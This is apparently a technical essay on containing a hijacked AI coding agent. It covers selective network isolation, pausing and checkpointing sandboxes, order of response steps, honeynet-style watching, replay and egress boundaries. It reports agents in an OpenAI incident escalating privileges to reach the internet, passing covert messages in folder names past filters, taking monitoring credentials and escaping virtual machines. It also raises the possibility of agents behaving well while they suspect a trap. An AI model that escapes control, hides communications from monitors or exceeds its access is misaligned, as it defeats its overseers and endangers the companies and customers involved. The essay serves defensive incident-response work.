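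On Linux, which most agent sandboxes run, Palo Alto Networks' product isolates machines by address and port alone (*Isolate an endpoint*, 2024). It leaves DNS open, along with outgoing encrypted web traffic for the administrator account, which matters if the agent has administrator rights. It also blocks network file storage, so a machine that keeps files there may freeze when someone tries to list them, which could hamper an investigation.

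### When several agents share a machine

These products were built for machines with one main user, and they work less well when ten agents share a server. Address-based rules can't separate the agents' traffic, because all ten use the same network card. Process-based rules work little better if every agent runs the same harness program and launches the same tools. A compromised agent might also exploit an exception for a log-shipping program, if the agent runs under the same account as that program and can make it send the agent's data.

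Isolating the whole server also stops the nine other agents, which makes a false alarm ten times as disruptive. Responders should therefore wait for stronger evidence before isolating it, even though a leak would do just as much harm. For coding agents like the one in the example, the chance that the alert is real would have to be about 1 in 50, rather than 1 in 500, to justify cutting the connection.

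Security vendors have begun to sell controls for individual agents, though the capabilities described here are so far the vendors' own claims. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026) describes a product that gives each agent its own permissions, so that responders can revoke one agent's access and leave the rest working. CrowdStrike launched a similar product in November 2026. According to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, the product stops an agent, prevents it from restarting and bars it from the company network.

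Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, says in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that stopping an agent is easy compared with knowing in time which one to stop and proving afterwards what it did. OpenAI's July incident supports his view. Hundreds of agents took part, and those that shared a login were hard to tell apart by their credentials. Agents on one server may also have read the same poisoned document, in which case isolating the whole server is the right decision. The cleanest solution is to give each agent its own sandbox and network interface before anything goes wrong, so that a rule for the whole sandbox affects only one agent.

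### The risk of spread inside the company

Any internal connection left open gives the agent a possible route to another machine. If that machine has internet access, the agent can reach the internet by taking it over. OpenAI's agents did this in July. In its first public account of the incident, OpenAI says they moved through its research environment, gaining privileges as they went, until they reached a machine with internet access.

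Restricting an internal service doesn't necessarily make it safe either. OpenAI reports in its technical account that after it limited the requests agents could send to Artifactory, agents began writing messages in folder names. Other agents found the folders and replied in the same way. A filter that looked only for stolen files would have missed these messages.

This objection is decisive against leaving all internal connections open. It is much weaker against a short allowlist, because each permitted service can be one that accepts a narrow kind of input and can't pass it on. For example, a log collector can accept new entries from the sandbox without letting it read or delete old ones, and the collector needs no internet access. An agent could still attack a flaw in the collector's software, and on July 19 OpenAI's agents did obtain credentials for the sensors of the company's monitoring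 tool. Responders who keep the collector connected are assuming that it is harder to break into than Artifactory was, and they should have tested this beforehand.

### The example agent under selective isolation

For the example agent, selective isolation keeps only one of the six connections.

| Connection | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model service | Cut | It is external, and without it the agent can't take another step |
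| Log collector | Keep, for adding entries only | It moves new evidence off a machine that the agent can alter |
| Package mirror | Cut | It can fetch from public registries, and investigators can read its logs without the sandbox |
| Internal code repository | Cut | A script could submit code that other machines would later run |
| DNS resolver | Cut | It passes unknown names to outside servers, and the sandbox can reach the collector by numeric address |
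| Web proxy | Cut | It forwards requests outside, and its log of earlier requests is already off the sandbox |

The code repository is the hardest connection to decide on. It is internal, so a policy of cutting only outside connections, read strictly, would leave it connected. But responders can cut it, because the developer can wait for the bug fix and the repository's server already has a record of everything the agent submitted. If the agent were running a payment service, responders might have to keep a database connected, and they would then have to weigh the lost payments against the risk that the agent damages or steals the data.

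Responders also keep the management channel open if it shares the sandbox's network.

If the company ran the model on its own servers, the agent's connection to it would be internal, and a rule that blocked only external traffic would not cut it. The agent could keep using the model to plan its next move, and could still reach every other internal machine. Responders would have to cut the connection to the model separately or stop the harness.

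In practice, this plan keeps open only one connection that a full cut would close, the one to the log collector, or two if the management channel needs an exception. The collector can then keep receiving system records of any script the agent left running. These records are useful if nothing else records the script's activity. If the host already records it, the collector adds little, and the full cut is safer.

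## The case for freezing the agent before changing its network

If responders pause the example sandbox from its host, any upload stops partway, and so does every program inside that might delete a file or overwrite memory. Cutting the network stops only the upload. Programs in the sandbox keep running, and some may react by destroying evidence, as the npm worm that GitLab analysed could. A paused program can't detect that it is offline, so it can't react.

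Someone who holds this position would therefore pause the sandbox, copy its memory and disk while nothing in it is changing, and only then change the network. The network change is still necessary because the danger returns as soon as a person or an automatic system resumes the machine.

### Collecting first what disappears first

Investigators who follow the order of volatility first collect the evidence that will vanish soonest. Brezinski and Killalea's version covers a whole computer system, from processor registers down to archival media. NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (2006) gives a finer order for the volatile data in a running operating system: network connections, logged-in users, memory contents, running programs, the files those programs have open, network settings, and the clock.

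Recording connections comes first because they can time out or close at any moment. Some practitioners prefer to copy memory first, before other tools disturb it. One argues in the forum thread *query related to volatile data* that connections may end during the copy, but analysis software can still find traces of closed connections in the memory image.

This disagreement arises because investigators usually collect evidence from a machine that is still changing, using tools that run on it. NIST warns that almost any action on a running system alters its volatile data, and that a program copying memory from inside the system usually overwrites some of it. A rootkit, malware that modifies the operating system to hide itself, can also make those tools report false results.

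Pausing from the host avoids most of this. Responders run nothing inside the sandbox and can copy its contents in any order. The rule still matters outside the sandbox, where logs expire and other machines keep running, so responders should collect that evidence while the sandbox is paused.

Brezinski and Killalea advise removing outside access first, even though doing so may trigger a deadman switch that wipes the machine. Pausing the machine also eases this conflict, because while it is paused, outsiders can't change it and its own programs can't wipe it.

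### Pausing a virtual machine

A virtual machine runs on a hypervisor, a program on the host that gives each virtual machine its share of processors and memory. Saving a virtual machine takes four steps.

1. Responders tell the hypervisor to stop running the machine's virtual processors. The programs inside halt between two instructions, and their memory stays in place on the host.
2. The hypervisor writes the memory, the processor registers and the state of the virtual devices to a file.
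3. It copies the virtual disk, or preserves the disk as it stands and sends any later changes to a new file.
4. Responders detach the virtual network card before anyone resumes the machine.

A few packets that the machine had already handed to the host may still leave after the first step.

The memory file can contain the code of a script that was never written to disk, the list of open connections, and their encryption keys. In the example, the harness also runs in the sandbox, so the file may include the exact text of its last request to the model, which a transcript like OpenClaw's lacks. Investigators may find only fragments of that text, as Walker and colleagues did with AutoGen.

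Pausing the machine also improves the disk copy. NIST advises against making a bit-for-bit copy of a whole disk on a running system, because the contents change during copying and nobody can check the result against the original. If the machine is paused, the copies of its memory and disk show the same moment. They still lack any files the sandbox kept on other machines, and may lack the memory of an attached graphics processor (GPU).

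### Checkpointing a container

A container shares the host's operating system kernel, so the hypervisor's pause works only if the container runs inside a virtual machine. On Linux, the host can instead freeze the container's processes. CRIU, an open-source tool, can save those processes to files and later restart them from the same point. According to CRIU's documentation, investigators can examine the saved memory, open files, sockets (the ends of network connections) and execution state.

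Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, has a checkpoint feature designed for forensics. The manual page, *Kubelet Checkpoint API*, lists the feature as beta since version 1.30 and enabled by default. An administrator names a container, and the software running it writes an archive of the container's memory and any files changed from the original image to the host's disk.

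This feature doesn't stop a leak, because the container continues running after the copy. Kubernetes' design document, *KEP-2008*, presents this as an advantage because an attacker should not learn that investigators have taken a copy. Kubernetes (2022) also warns that an attacker might notice attempts to inspect a live container. Secrecy is useful when investigators want to study a patient intruder, but in the example, leaving the container running would let an upload script resume as soon as the copy was finished.

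The feature also copies one container at a time. Kubernetes groups related containers into pods, and the other containers in a pod keep running during the copy. If the harness and the shell were in separate containers, their copies would be from different moments.

In August 2026, Kubernetes (2026) added an experimental feature in version 1.37 that checkpoints a whole pod. It freezes all the pod's containers during the copy, but according to Kubernetes' *KEP-5823* (2026), this version always resumes them afterwards. The designers built it to shorten slow program startups and to recover from failures. They have reserved an option to leave the pod stopped, but have not implemented it. However, a working group that Kubernetes (2026) announced in January lists forensics among its uses for checkpoints.

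For now, responders on Kubernetes have to freeze the container with another tool on the host, or block its network before making the checkpoint. They should test in advance whether their checkpoint software accepts a container that is already frozen.

Responders also need to make sure they are copying the right pod. If the platform has deleted the agent's pod and started another with the same name, a request by name could copy the clean replacement. Kubernetes lets the requester include the original pod's unique identifier, so the checkpoint fails if the pod has been replaced.

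### Copying only the disk

A disk snapshot saves files and leaves the machine running. Sysdig, a security vendor, points out that AWS's disk snapshots don't capture the state of running programs. A snapshot of the example sandbox would still be valuable, because the transcript is on its disk. But it would miss a script that existed only in memory, and the agent could delete files before the snapshot began.

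| Method | What it saves | What it misses | Does the agent keep running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a virtual machine, then copy its memory and disk | Memory, processes, connection list and local files | Files on other machines; sometimes GPU memory | No, until someone resumes it |
| Kubernetes container checkpoint | One container's memory, open files, sockets and changed files | Other containers in the pod; some containers with GPUs can't be copied at all | Yes, once the copy is finished |
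| Kubernetes pod checkpoint (experimental) | The running state of all containers in the pod | Attached storage volumes, shared memory and GPUs | Yes, once the copy is finished |
| Disk snapshot | Files | Memory, processes and open connections | Yes, throughout |

### How much leaks during a live copy

Suppose the example sandbox has 16 GB of memory and responders copy the memory over a link of 1 gigabit per second, or 125 MB per second. The copy takes 128 seconds. If a script is uploading data over a separate connection at 10 MB per second, it sends about 1.3 GB in that time, enough for 256 copies of the customer file. If responders pause the machine first, the script sends nothing during the copy. All these speeds and sizes are assumptions.

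If *M* is the amount of memory, *B* the copying speed and *u* the upload speed, *uM*/*B* of data can escape during a live copy. Faster storage doesn't solve the problem for a small file. At 1 GB per second, the copy takes 16 seconds and the script still sends 160 MB. Responders would have to copy the memory at 32 GB per second to finish within the half second it takes to send the 5 MB customer file.

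These figures are a strong reason not to copy a machine's memory while it is still online, but a weaker reason to pause it before cutting the network. Responders could cut the network first and then copy the running machine, which would stop the upload just as a pause would. Pausing would then improve only the evidence. Without a pause, the image would mix memory from different points over 128 seconds, and programs in the sandbox could keep changing files or wipe them.

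Copying speed becomes a bigger problem when many agents are involved. Saving a thousand such sandboxes one after another over the same link would take about a day and a half. Responders can pause all thousand quickly, but each one occupies memory on its host until they have copied it. At that scale, they would probably save full memory for a few sandboxes and only disks and transcripts for the rest.

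Timeouts can also interrupt a copy. Kubernetes allows two minutes by default for a container checkpoint, but a host writing 16 GB at 125 MB per second would need 128 seconds. Responders can set a longer limit, but only before making the request. A large archive can fill the host's disk, which may lead Kubernetes to treat the host as unhealthy.

### What happens to open connections

Each end of a network connection keeps its own record of it, so pausing the sandbox doesn't immediately close the connection on the remote server. The server waits, may resend data and eventually times out. If responders resume the sandbox before then, an upload in progress may continue. If they resume it later, its old connections will no longer work, and a program designed to wipe the disk when it goes offline could do so. Responders should therefore keep the original sandbox paused until they have saved everything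 they need, then shut it down without resuming it.

The saved memory still lists the connections that were open when the agent was paused, even if the remote ends have since closed them. Selective isolation can lose this evidence.

Investigators can start a restored copy to see what the programs would have done next. The copy resumes from the saved state and behaves as though its old connections were still open, but those connections will usually fail. Kubernetes does not guarantee that a restored pod keeps its network identity, and a connection can't continue if the address at one end has changed.

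Broken connections suit an investigation, though they are a problem for a service that has to survive a move. If investigators restored the copy on the company network with its old address and working logins, it could resume the upload or start using those logins. They should run the copy on a network that traffic can't leave and keep the master copy elsewhere, in case a program in the restored sandbox starts deleting files.

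### What a sandbox snapshot can't hold

The snapshot covers only what was in the sandbox. If the harness runs on another server, the agent's instructions, conversation and pending tool calls are on that server, and responders have to save them separately. The harness may also replace a paused sandbox, as it would a disconnected one, so responders have to suspend the session at the harness before they pause the sandbox, or at the same moment.

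The model server also holds temporary working state, including intermediate calculations that save it from reprocessing the whole conversation at each step. Outside customers normally can't copy this state. Losing it does little harm if investigators have the full text and the provider still offers the same model, because the server can recompute it. The agent's next action may still differ, though, because a model's output is usually partly random.

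A request may also be in progress when the pause takes effect. The provider's server can finish its answer, but the paused harness can't read it or carry out any tool call it contains. If someone resumes the machine soon afterward, the harness may receive the answer and act on it, which is another reason to keep the original machine paused. Investigators can ask the provider for the answer if it was logged.

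Other agents need their own snapshots. If several of them exchanged messages, snapshots taken at different times may show a reply in one sandbox but not the message that prompted it. Kubernetes leaves it to outside tools to coordinate checkpoints across several pods.

### Freezing the task queues

Agents often leave work for other programs in a task queue, a list of jobs waiting for a free worker. In the example, the agent could submit code to the internal repository, which could then queue a job to build and test it on another machine. If that code contained the customer records and the build machine had internet access, the job could send the records out while the agent's sandbox was paused.

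To freeze a queue, responders should stop it from handing out jobs but keep the jobs, because they show what the agent asked for and may include the document that hijacked it. Responders also have to find any job that another worker has already started, since the freeze won't affect it.

Queues that feed work to agents create a different problem, because many of them give a job to a second worker if the first doesn't finish in time. If the compromised agent was working on a poisoned document when responders paused it, the queue might pass that document to a healthy agent a few minutes later. Responders need to freeze the queue before the job's time limit expires.

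Holding a shared queue also delays everyone else who uses it, which makes a false alarm more disruptive. If the queue records which agent created or received each job, responders can hold only the suspect agent's jobs.

### In what order should responders act?

Dehghantanha's 2026 survey gives a containment sequence for a compromised agent: revoke its credentials, block egress, freeze queues and snapshot sandboxes. The sequence includes all the necessary actions, but their order doesn't suit the example agent.

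Revoking credentials first makes sense if an attacker may already be using a stolen login from another machine, because neither pausing the sandbox nor cutting its network would stop that. But revocation doesn't stop a script from uploading the customer file to a server that needs no company login. A program that keeps checking its stolen token, such as the worm that Marinho analysed, could also detect the revocation and react. If responders pause the sandbox first, the copy of the worm inside it can't react when they revoke the token, though copies on other machines could still detect the change.

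The survey's sequence also leaves the sandbox running for three steps before anyone saves its memory. In that time, programs inside can delete files, and the list of open connections can change. Blocking outbound traffic in the second step prevents further leaks over the network but doesn't prevent these losses.

The order may not be deliberate. Elsewhere in the survey, Dehghantanha lists blocking egress before revoking credentials, and doesn't explain either order. A separate description of an emergency stop repeats the first three actions but ends by terminating the sandboxes. Responders who followed that version without first taking a snapshot would destroy the volatile evidence.

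For the example agent, with the harness inside a sandbox that responders can pause at once, a better sequence is:

1. Pause the sandbox from the host.
2. Freeze the build queue and revoke the agent's credentials, with different people doing the two jobs in parallel.
3. Detach the sandbox's network card.
4. Copy the memory and disk, and leave the original paused.

The third step takes seconds and doesn't alter the saved programs as long as the machine stays paused. Doing it before the long copy protects against someone resuming the sandbox by mistake. If responders can't pause the machine within seconds, they should block egress first and accept some loss of evidence.

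### Machines that can't be paused, or can't be trusted

If a company rents its sandboxes and the provider offers no way to pause them or copy their memory, responders can't carry out this plan. They can still save the disk, if the provider allows it, and collect records from the harness. A developer's laptop usually has no host underneath it, so responders have to run a memory-copying program on the laptop itself, with the drawbacks that NIST describes. A company should check what its sandboxes support before it relies on freezing them.

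The platform may also interfere with a frozen agent. Dehghantanha recommends connecting health checks to automatic quarantine or restart, but a paused sandbox can't answer a health check, so freezing it could trigger either response. Kubernetes suspends its own checks during a pod checkpoint, but other parts of the system may still evict or delete a frozen pod, according to Kubernetes. As with a network cut, responders have to switch off automatic replacement before freezing the agent.

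An agent that has taken control of the machine running its sandbox can interfere with a freeze. On July 9, one of OpenAI's agents controlled the virtual machine under its sandbox. Freezing the sandbox from inside that virtual machine would have been unreliable, because the agent controlled the software needed to do it. Pausing the virtual machine from the physical host would have worked, unless the agent had escaped to that host too.

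Responders should therefore pause the agent from at least one layer below the deepest one it may control. In later tests, OpenAI's agents broke out of virtual machines. If responders suspect such an escape, they can't trust any control on the physical machine, and they have to cut the machine's traffic on separate network equipment before trying to save a copy of its memory.

Finally, a snapshot duplicates the data that responders are trying to protect. The memory file may contain the customer records, the key for the model service and every password the agent loaded. Kubernetes warns that once someone moves a checkpoint to another system, whoever owns the checkpoint there can read all the saved memory. According to Kubernetes, removing only the secrets isn't practical. They remain in any sandbox investigators restore.

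Revoking credentials before the copy leaves the host makes the stolen passwords and tokens in it useless, if responders find them all. Nobody can revoke customer records, so the copy also needs its own secure storage. Pod checkpoints add another risk because they let ordinary users with the right permission copy a pod's entire memory, which the older feature allows only administrators to do. Companies should not give that permission to an agent's login, because a compromised agent could use it to copy the memory of neighbouring pods.

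## The case for watching the agent under restricted traffic

A snapshot records what the agent had done up to one moment. It can't show where a script would have sent the customer file if the script hadn't yet fetched the address, or which other agents would have answered a message. Supporters of this position would therefore let the agent continue, restrict its traffic so that it can't do harm, and record what it does next. An agent that keeps working can reveal its goal, where it sends data and which other agents are helping it. The position requires both restricting the traffic and watching the agent, so simply leaving a run alone, as OpenAI's staff did on June 27, doesn't qualify.

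### Two early experiments with human intruders

In August 1986, an intruder broke into computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how the staff left his way in open and recorded everything he typed. They attached printers and small computers to the incoming lines instead of installing software on the machines he had entered, so he couldn't detect the recording even with full control of those machines. If he used a stolen account, an alarm paged an operator. The operator could disconnect him when he began deleting files, or add noise that looked like a network fault when he downloaded sensitive ones.

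Over ten months, the staff watched him attack about 450 computers and get into more than 30. They learned that he was using the laboratory to reach military sites, where he searched for words such as "nuclear". His calls were too short to trace to a single telephone, so the staff wrote fake memos about missile defence and set an alarm on them. He spent more than an hour reading them, which gave the technicians time to complete the trace. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to the invented secretary named in the memos, asking for documents. Until then the staff had no sign that he was sharing what he found, and they could not have learned it from a copy of their disks.

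Other organizations bore much of the risk. The staff or the authorities usually warned the managers of the computers the intruder attacked, and most of those managers shut him out immediately. Stoll asks whether staying open made the laboratory a party to the attacks. He answers that shutting the intruder out would hardly have reduced his access to the military network, and would have stopped the staff from watching him. That reasoning is much weaker for the example agent, because cutting off its sandbox stops it unless it has leaked a credential or has accomplices.

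In January 1991, an intruder tried to obtain the password file from an internet gateway at AT&T Bell Laboratories. In *An Evening with Berferd*, Cheswick recounts sending him a fake one. Five days later, an administrator in France found the file on his own machine and wrote to ask about it, which revealed another computer the intruder was using.

Cheswick first imitated the gateway by hand, pretending it was slow and badly run. During the first night, the intruder sent a command to delete every file. The command had no effect on the imitation, but Cheswick thinks the machine's odd behaviour had confused the intruder, who wanted to cover his tracks. An unconvincing imitation can therefore provoke an intruder into trying to destroy the evidence that responders want to keep.

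Cheswick and his colleagues then built a "jail", a closed-off part of a real machine that logged each session. On May 1, the intruder used it to probe about a hundred outside sites. He broke into none of them, and only three noticed. Those three asked Cheswick to keep the jail open because its logs showed exactly what the intruder had tried, but he closed it two days later at management's request. Cheswick concluded that the jail was "not worth the effort" because it was too hard to get right and never quite secure. It also didn't identify the intruder. Wietse Venema of Eindhoven University did that by tracking down a group of Dutch hackers.

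### Control before capture

The Honeynet Project's *Know Your Enemy* (2005) turned this kind of watching into a general design. A honeynet is a network of real machines that researchers set up for intruders to attack. Its two main requirements are data control, which limits the harm an intruder can do to others, and data capture, which records everything the intruder does. Data control takes priority if the two conflict.

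The Honeynet Project recommends several overlapping controls, such as counting outbound connections, blocking known attacks and capping bandwidth. These should fail closed, so that all outbound traffic stops if a filter crashes or a disk fills up. Records should be kept on a separate machine where the intruder can't alter them. A trained person should watch any suspected break-in live and be ready to shut the honeynet down. The project warns that some risk to outsiders remains even with all these measures.

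A honeynet holds no real data and does no real work, so almost any traffic from it is suspicious. The example sandbox, however, holds real customer records and has a legitimate coding task. Observers must distinguish bug-fixing from theft, and if a control fails, real data gets out. Responders could replace the customer file with invented records before letting the agent continue, but the real records may still be in memory or in the conversation.

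### Six choices for each connection

Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues (2011), in *GQ*, describe a system for studying captured malware that still needs the internet. If researchers run such malware without limits, it sends spam and attacks other people. If they isolate it completely, it usually stops working, because it can't reach the server that gives it commands. GQ instead makes a separate decision about each connection. A gateway reports every new connection to a containment server, kept apart from the infected machines, which chooses among six actions:

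- **Forward:** let the connection through unchanged.
- **Limit:** let it through at a restricted rate.
- **Drop:** block it.
- **Redirect:** send it to a different destination.
- **Reflect:** send it to a server inside the system, which either accepts anything or imitates the real service.
- **Rewrite:** pass it through the containment server, which can change the content, end the exchange early or invent replies.

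The researchers first redirect all of the malware's traffic to a server that accepts it without giving a meaningful answer, and study what the malware tried to do. Then they permit the narrowest traffic that seems safe, such as web requests of one particular form, and run the malware again. They repeat this until only the malware's command connection reaches the internet. In one activity report, GQ forwarded 682 connections from a spam program called Grum to its command server and redirected 144,997 mail connections. The program kept working although less than half a percent of its connections reached the internet.

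The team operated GQ for six years. In early 2006, it caught 66 worms, which took between 4 seconds and almost 8 minutes to infect the next machine, so a short observation would have missed some of them. In 2008, the team studied Storm, a network of hijacked computers. Reflected traffic showed Storm's operators trying to use its relay machines to log in to other people's servers and insert malicious code into web pages. Articles at the time often stated that the relays did no harm themselves, and a looser policy based on those articles would have let the attacks through.

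Imitating outside services was difficult. One spam program, Waledac, stopped when the imitation mail server didn't greet it as Google's would. The researchers let a single harmless-looking test message go to Gmail, and their addresses landed on a public blocklist because Google recognized the program's own greeting. They later had the imitation server fetch the genuine greeting from the intended target and pass it to the program. Other spam programs failed before sending a message because the imitation server followed the mail standard more strictly than they did.

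GQ ran conventional malware, and some of the conditions that made it safe may not hold for AI agents. Kreibich and colleagues assume that the malware can't break out of its virtual machine, but OpenAI's agents broke out of theirs in later tests. The researchers could also run a sample repeatedly while they refined the rules, whereas responders see a live incident only once. Kreibich and colleagues consider the method safe only while they can tell attack traffic from command traffic. An agent's connection to its model is harder to judge, because the same request can contain both the task and the customer records.

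### GQ's choices applied to the example agent

The example agent could send the customer file almost instantly, so responders can't design the restrictions while it runs. They would have to pause the sandbox and set up the rules and imitation services before resuming it.

| Connection | Choice | What responders do | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | Forward and limit | Hold each answer until a person has read the action it requests | The agent's next step, before it happens |
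| Log collector | Forward | Accept new entries only | What the agent and its scripts do on the machine |
| Package mirror | Redirect | Substitute a copy with no route to public registries | Which packages the agent requests, and any attempt to exploit the mirror |
| Internal code repository | Redirect | Substitute a disposable copy that starts no build jobs | Which code the agent would submit |
| DNS resolver | Rewrite | Answer every outside name with the address of an imitation web server, and pass nothing on | The names of intended destinations |
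| Web proxy | Reflect | Send requests to the imitation web server, which accepts uploads | What the agent tries to send, and where |
| Anything else | Drop | Block and record the attempt | Numeric addresses the agent tries to reach directly |

The agent's only remaining connection outside the company is to the model service. If a script uploads the customer file, the imitation server receives it, and the responders see the contents and the intended address. But many programs refuse an encrypted connection to a server whose certificate they don't trust. If the script does this, the responders learn only the destination's name.

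Responders stand to gain the most from watching when a script has to ask an outside server where to send the file. They could remove everything the server doesn't need from this one request, let it through, and redirect the upload that follows to a server they control. But an attacker can tell from the request that the script is still running, and responders may not be able to tell whether some harmless-looking part of the request encodes stolen data.

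For many hijacked agents, investigators would gain less from watching than Stoll did, because he had to infer the intruder's aims from months of printouts. The example agent's transcript may already contain the hidden instruction, including its purpose and the address it names.

### Planted credentials

A planted credential is a fake login that nobody has a legitimate reason to use and that sets off an alarm when someone tries it. In the example, the company could put a false database password in the billing software's settings. If each sandbox has a different password, any attempt to use one also shows which sandbox it came from. The login should not give access to anything real, but it could open an imitation database that records what the visitor looks for.

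NIST's 2025 guidance tells responders to check any decoys already in place for information about an attacker's behaviour. Decoys that a company planted before the incident are especially useful because they keep working after the agent is fully cut off from the network. If someone tries the false password from outside, responders learn that the settings file has probably leaked, without having to leave the agent running. Invented customer records with a monitored email address would work like Stoll's fictional secretary.

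An unused decoy password doesn't rule out theft, because a thief may have copied it and not tried it yet. If someone does use it, the resulting alarm doesn't prove there is an attacker. One of OpenAI's agents tried a stranger's exposed login because it couldn't find a file it needed, and a similar agent might try a decoy password for the same reason. Responders who add decoys during an incident should copy the disk first, because adding files changes the evidence.

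### Can people keep up with an agent?

Stoll's operator had time to react because the intruder typed his commands by hand. A person watching logs in real time could not have contained the hundreds of agents in OpenAI's July incident.

Responders can slow an AI agent, unlike a human intruder, by holding each of the model's answers while someone reads it. At 30 seconds per answer, a run of 200 steps would take an extra hour and forty minutes. This needs a proxy that can read the traffic to the model service, and the harness may time out if the wait is too long. Holding answers doesn't stop scripts that are already running, so responders depend entirely on the automatic rules for those. One person can review only a few agents at a time.

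### An agent that suspects a trap

InformIT's *Honeynet Project*, an extract from the project's book, explains that a moderately skilled attacker might recognize commercial decoys by telltale signs and move on to safer targets. The project therefore wanted real systems instead of imitations. A language model may recognize such signs too, especially if its training text included descriptions of decoys. A capable agent could also compare a website it suspects is fake with what it knows of the real one.

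An agent that suspects a trap may behave well until it believes the trap is gone, or it may become more reckless. In the incidents Siddik reviewed, models whose instructions described an offline simulation broke into real organizations. An agent that takes the company's imitation services for another exercise might attack them even though it would have left the real ones alone. Responders can't rule out suspicion just because the agent's recorded reasoning doesn't mention it. They can trust the behavior of a simple upload script more because it follows fixed instructions, although even simple programs can check their surroundings, as Waledac did.

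### Delayed containment and liability

The 2012 edition of NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* accepts that some organizations, after consulting their lawyers, redirect an attacker to a separate monitored environment to gather evidence, but says they should not monitor an attacker in any other way. An organization that knows about a compromise and lets it continue may be liable if the attacker uses the compromised system against others. NIST also calls delayed containment dangerous because the attacker could gain more access or compromise other systems.

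In its 2025 revision, NIST repeats the advice to consult lawyers and the warning about danger, but the passage no longer mentions liability. Companies may still be liable. WithSecure (2023), a security vendor, argues that current law and regulation largely prevent companies from delaying a clean-up to gather intelligence on an attacker, and that a delay could anger regulators and customers.

Watching the example agent comes close to the arrangement that NIST accepts if most of the agent's connections are redirected, but not if its ordinary web proxy stays connected. The difference matters because outsiders have no say in the decision to watch. If the restrictions fail with probability *q* and a failure costs *L*, the expected loss from watching is *qL*. With a one-in-a-hundred chance of failure and a million dollars of harm, that is 10,000 dollars. If customers bear most of the harm, a company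 that counts only its own losses will be too willing to watch.

### Replaying a captured agent in a closed copy

Investigators can avoid much of this risk by shutting the original agent down and studying a copy. Unlike watching the live agent, this doesn't delay containment. If responders saved a snapshot, investigators can restore it on a network with no outbound access, give it imitation services to connect to, and run it as often as they like. They can also replace the real customer records with invented ones.

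The agent still needs answers from a model. Investigators can feed the harness the answers recorded in the original run. This reconstructs what the agent did and what its scripts would have done, but only up to the last recorded answer. It also fails when a tool returns a different result than it did originally, because the next recorded answer no longer fits. Alternatively, investigators can reconnect the copy to the model. The agent can then take new steps, but the copy now has one outside connection, which needs the same care as in live watching.

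A model's output usually varies between runs, so one replay can't establish what the original agent would have done next, but many replays can show how often it does something. Suppose investigators restart the agent 50 times from just before it read a README file containing a suspicious line, and 50 more times with that line removed. If the agent opens the customer file in 40 runs with the line and in none without it, the line very probably caused the behaviour. Live watching can't provide this comparison because the agent goes through the incident only once.

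Replays can easily miss rare behaviour. If an agent does something with probability *p* in each run, the chance of never seeing it in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After 50 runs without an upload, the true rate could still be almost 6 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Investigators would need 149 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing behaviour that occurs in 2 percent of runs. The provider may also have changed or withdrawn the model by then, in which case the replays would test a different agent.

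A closed copy can't reproduce the outside world either. Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti, in *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems*, point out that malware often depends on outside servers whose state researchers don't control, so they can't repeat an experiment reliably. Replaying an agent has the same problem if the agent was receiving instructions from an attacker's server or replies from other agents. Investigators can make up these messages, but the agent may not react to them as it would to the real ones.

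Live watching is therefore worth considering mainly when the missing information depends on an outside party who may soon disappear, such as an attacker whose server is still giving out upload addresses. For the example agent, responders have no evidence of such a server when the alert arrives, so they should freeze the sandbox and check its memory and transcript for signs of one before deciding whether to let anything run again.

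## How to separate internal from external traffic

Responders can cut one agent's outside connections while keeping its log connection only if the company has built its network to allow that. If ten agents share a network card, or an internal service forwards requests to the internet, nobody can change that setup in the seconds after an alert. Before an incident, the company has to build a boundary around each sandbox, write the rules responders will apply, and test both.

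### Building the boundary in layers

Each agent needs its own network identity so that responders can cut it off without disconnecting the others. On Linux, a network namespace gives a group of processes its own network interfaces, addresses, routes and firewall rules. A virtual machine has all of these and its own kernel. The host should assign each namespace or virtual machine one address and drop any packet sent from it with a different source address. Otherwise, an agent with administrator rights could take a neighbour's address and avoid the rules for its own address.

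On Kubernetes, each agent should have its own pod, and the pod must not share the network of the machine it runs on (the node). According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, most network software can't distinguish the traffic of a pod that shares the node's network from the node's own traffic, and ignores policies that select that pod.

Most machines have a default route, which carries any packet that no more specific route covers, usually toward the internet. The sandbox should have routes only to the few internal services it needs, and no default route. Anyone with administrator rights inside the sandbox can add one, so the gateway that carries the sandbox's traffic must also have no route to the internet for that traffic. Only the egress proxy, which relays all outside requests, can reach the internet.

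The firewall then blocks all traffic that no rule permits. Its rules should name single addresses and ports, because permitting the company's whole internal range would let the agent reach every other machine. The rules have to cover both IPv4 and IPv6, since blocking only IPv4 leaves a way out on a network that carries both. On a rented cloud machine, they should also block the metadata address, a local address where programs can fetch credentials for the company's cloud account.

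Kubernetes network policies are guaranteed to block only three common protocols, so other traffic, such as pings, may still get through. They also can't block traffic between a pod and its node, and they don't log refused connections. A company that needs these controls has to add them on the node or in other software.

The sandbox's DNS resolver should answer only for permitted services and forward no queries. The sandbox doesn't need to look up outside names, because it can send a website's name to the egress proxy, which looks up the address. In the example, the resolver passes unknown names to outside servers, so the company should give its sandboxes a different resolver.

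According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking*, security groups (the firewall rules attached to each machine) have no effect on traffic to Amazon's built-in DNS resolver. A sandbox whose security group permits no outbound traffic can therefore still send DNS queries unless the customer filters them with a separate DNS firewall.

The egress proxy can apply finer rules than the firewall, but how fine depends on whether it can read encrypted requests. Without decrypting them, it can see which site the sandbox contacts, when, and how much data it sends. Vercel, which rents out sandboxes, handles ordinary permitted traffic this way. According to its *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, Vercel's firewall reads the site's name from the start of the encrypted connection, checks it against the permitted domains, and passes the rest through unread.

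If the company wants to let the agent read one documentation site but not upload to it, the proxy has to see each request's method (whether it fetches or sends data) and path (the part of the address after the site's name). To do this, the proxy ends the sandbox's encrypted connection and opens a second one to the site. Programs in the sandbox accept this only if the company has installed its own certificate authority there, which lets the proxy present a certificate in any site's name. Some programs accept only one particular certificate and will stop working. The proxy also handles passwords and customer data in readable form, so the company has to protect it and its logs.

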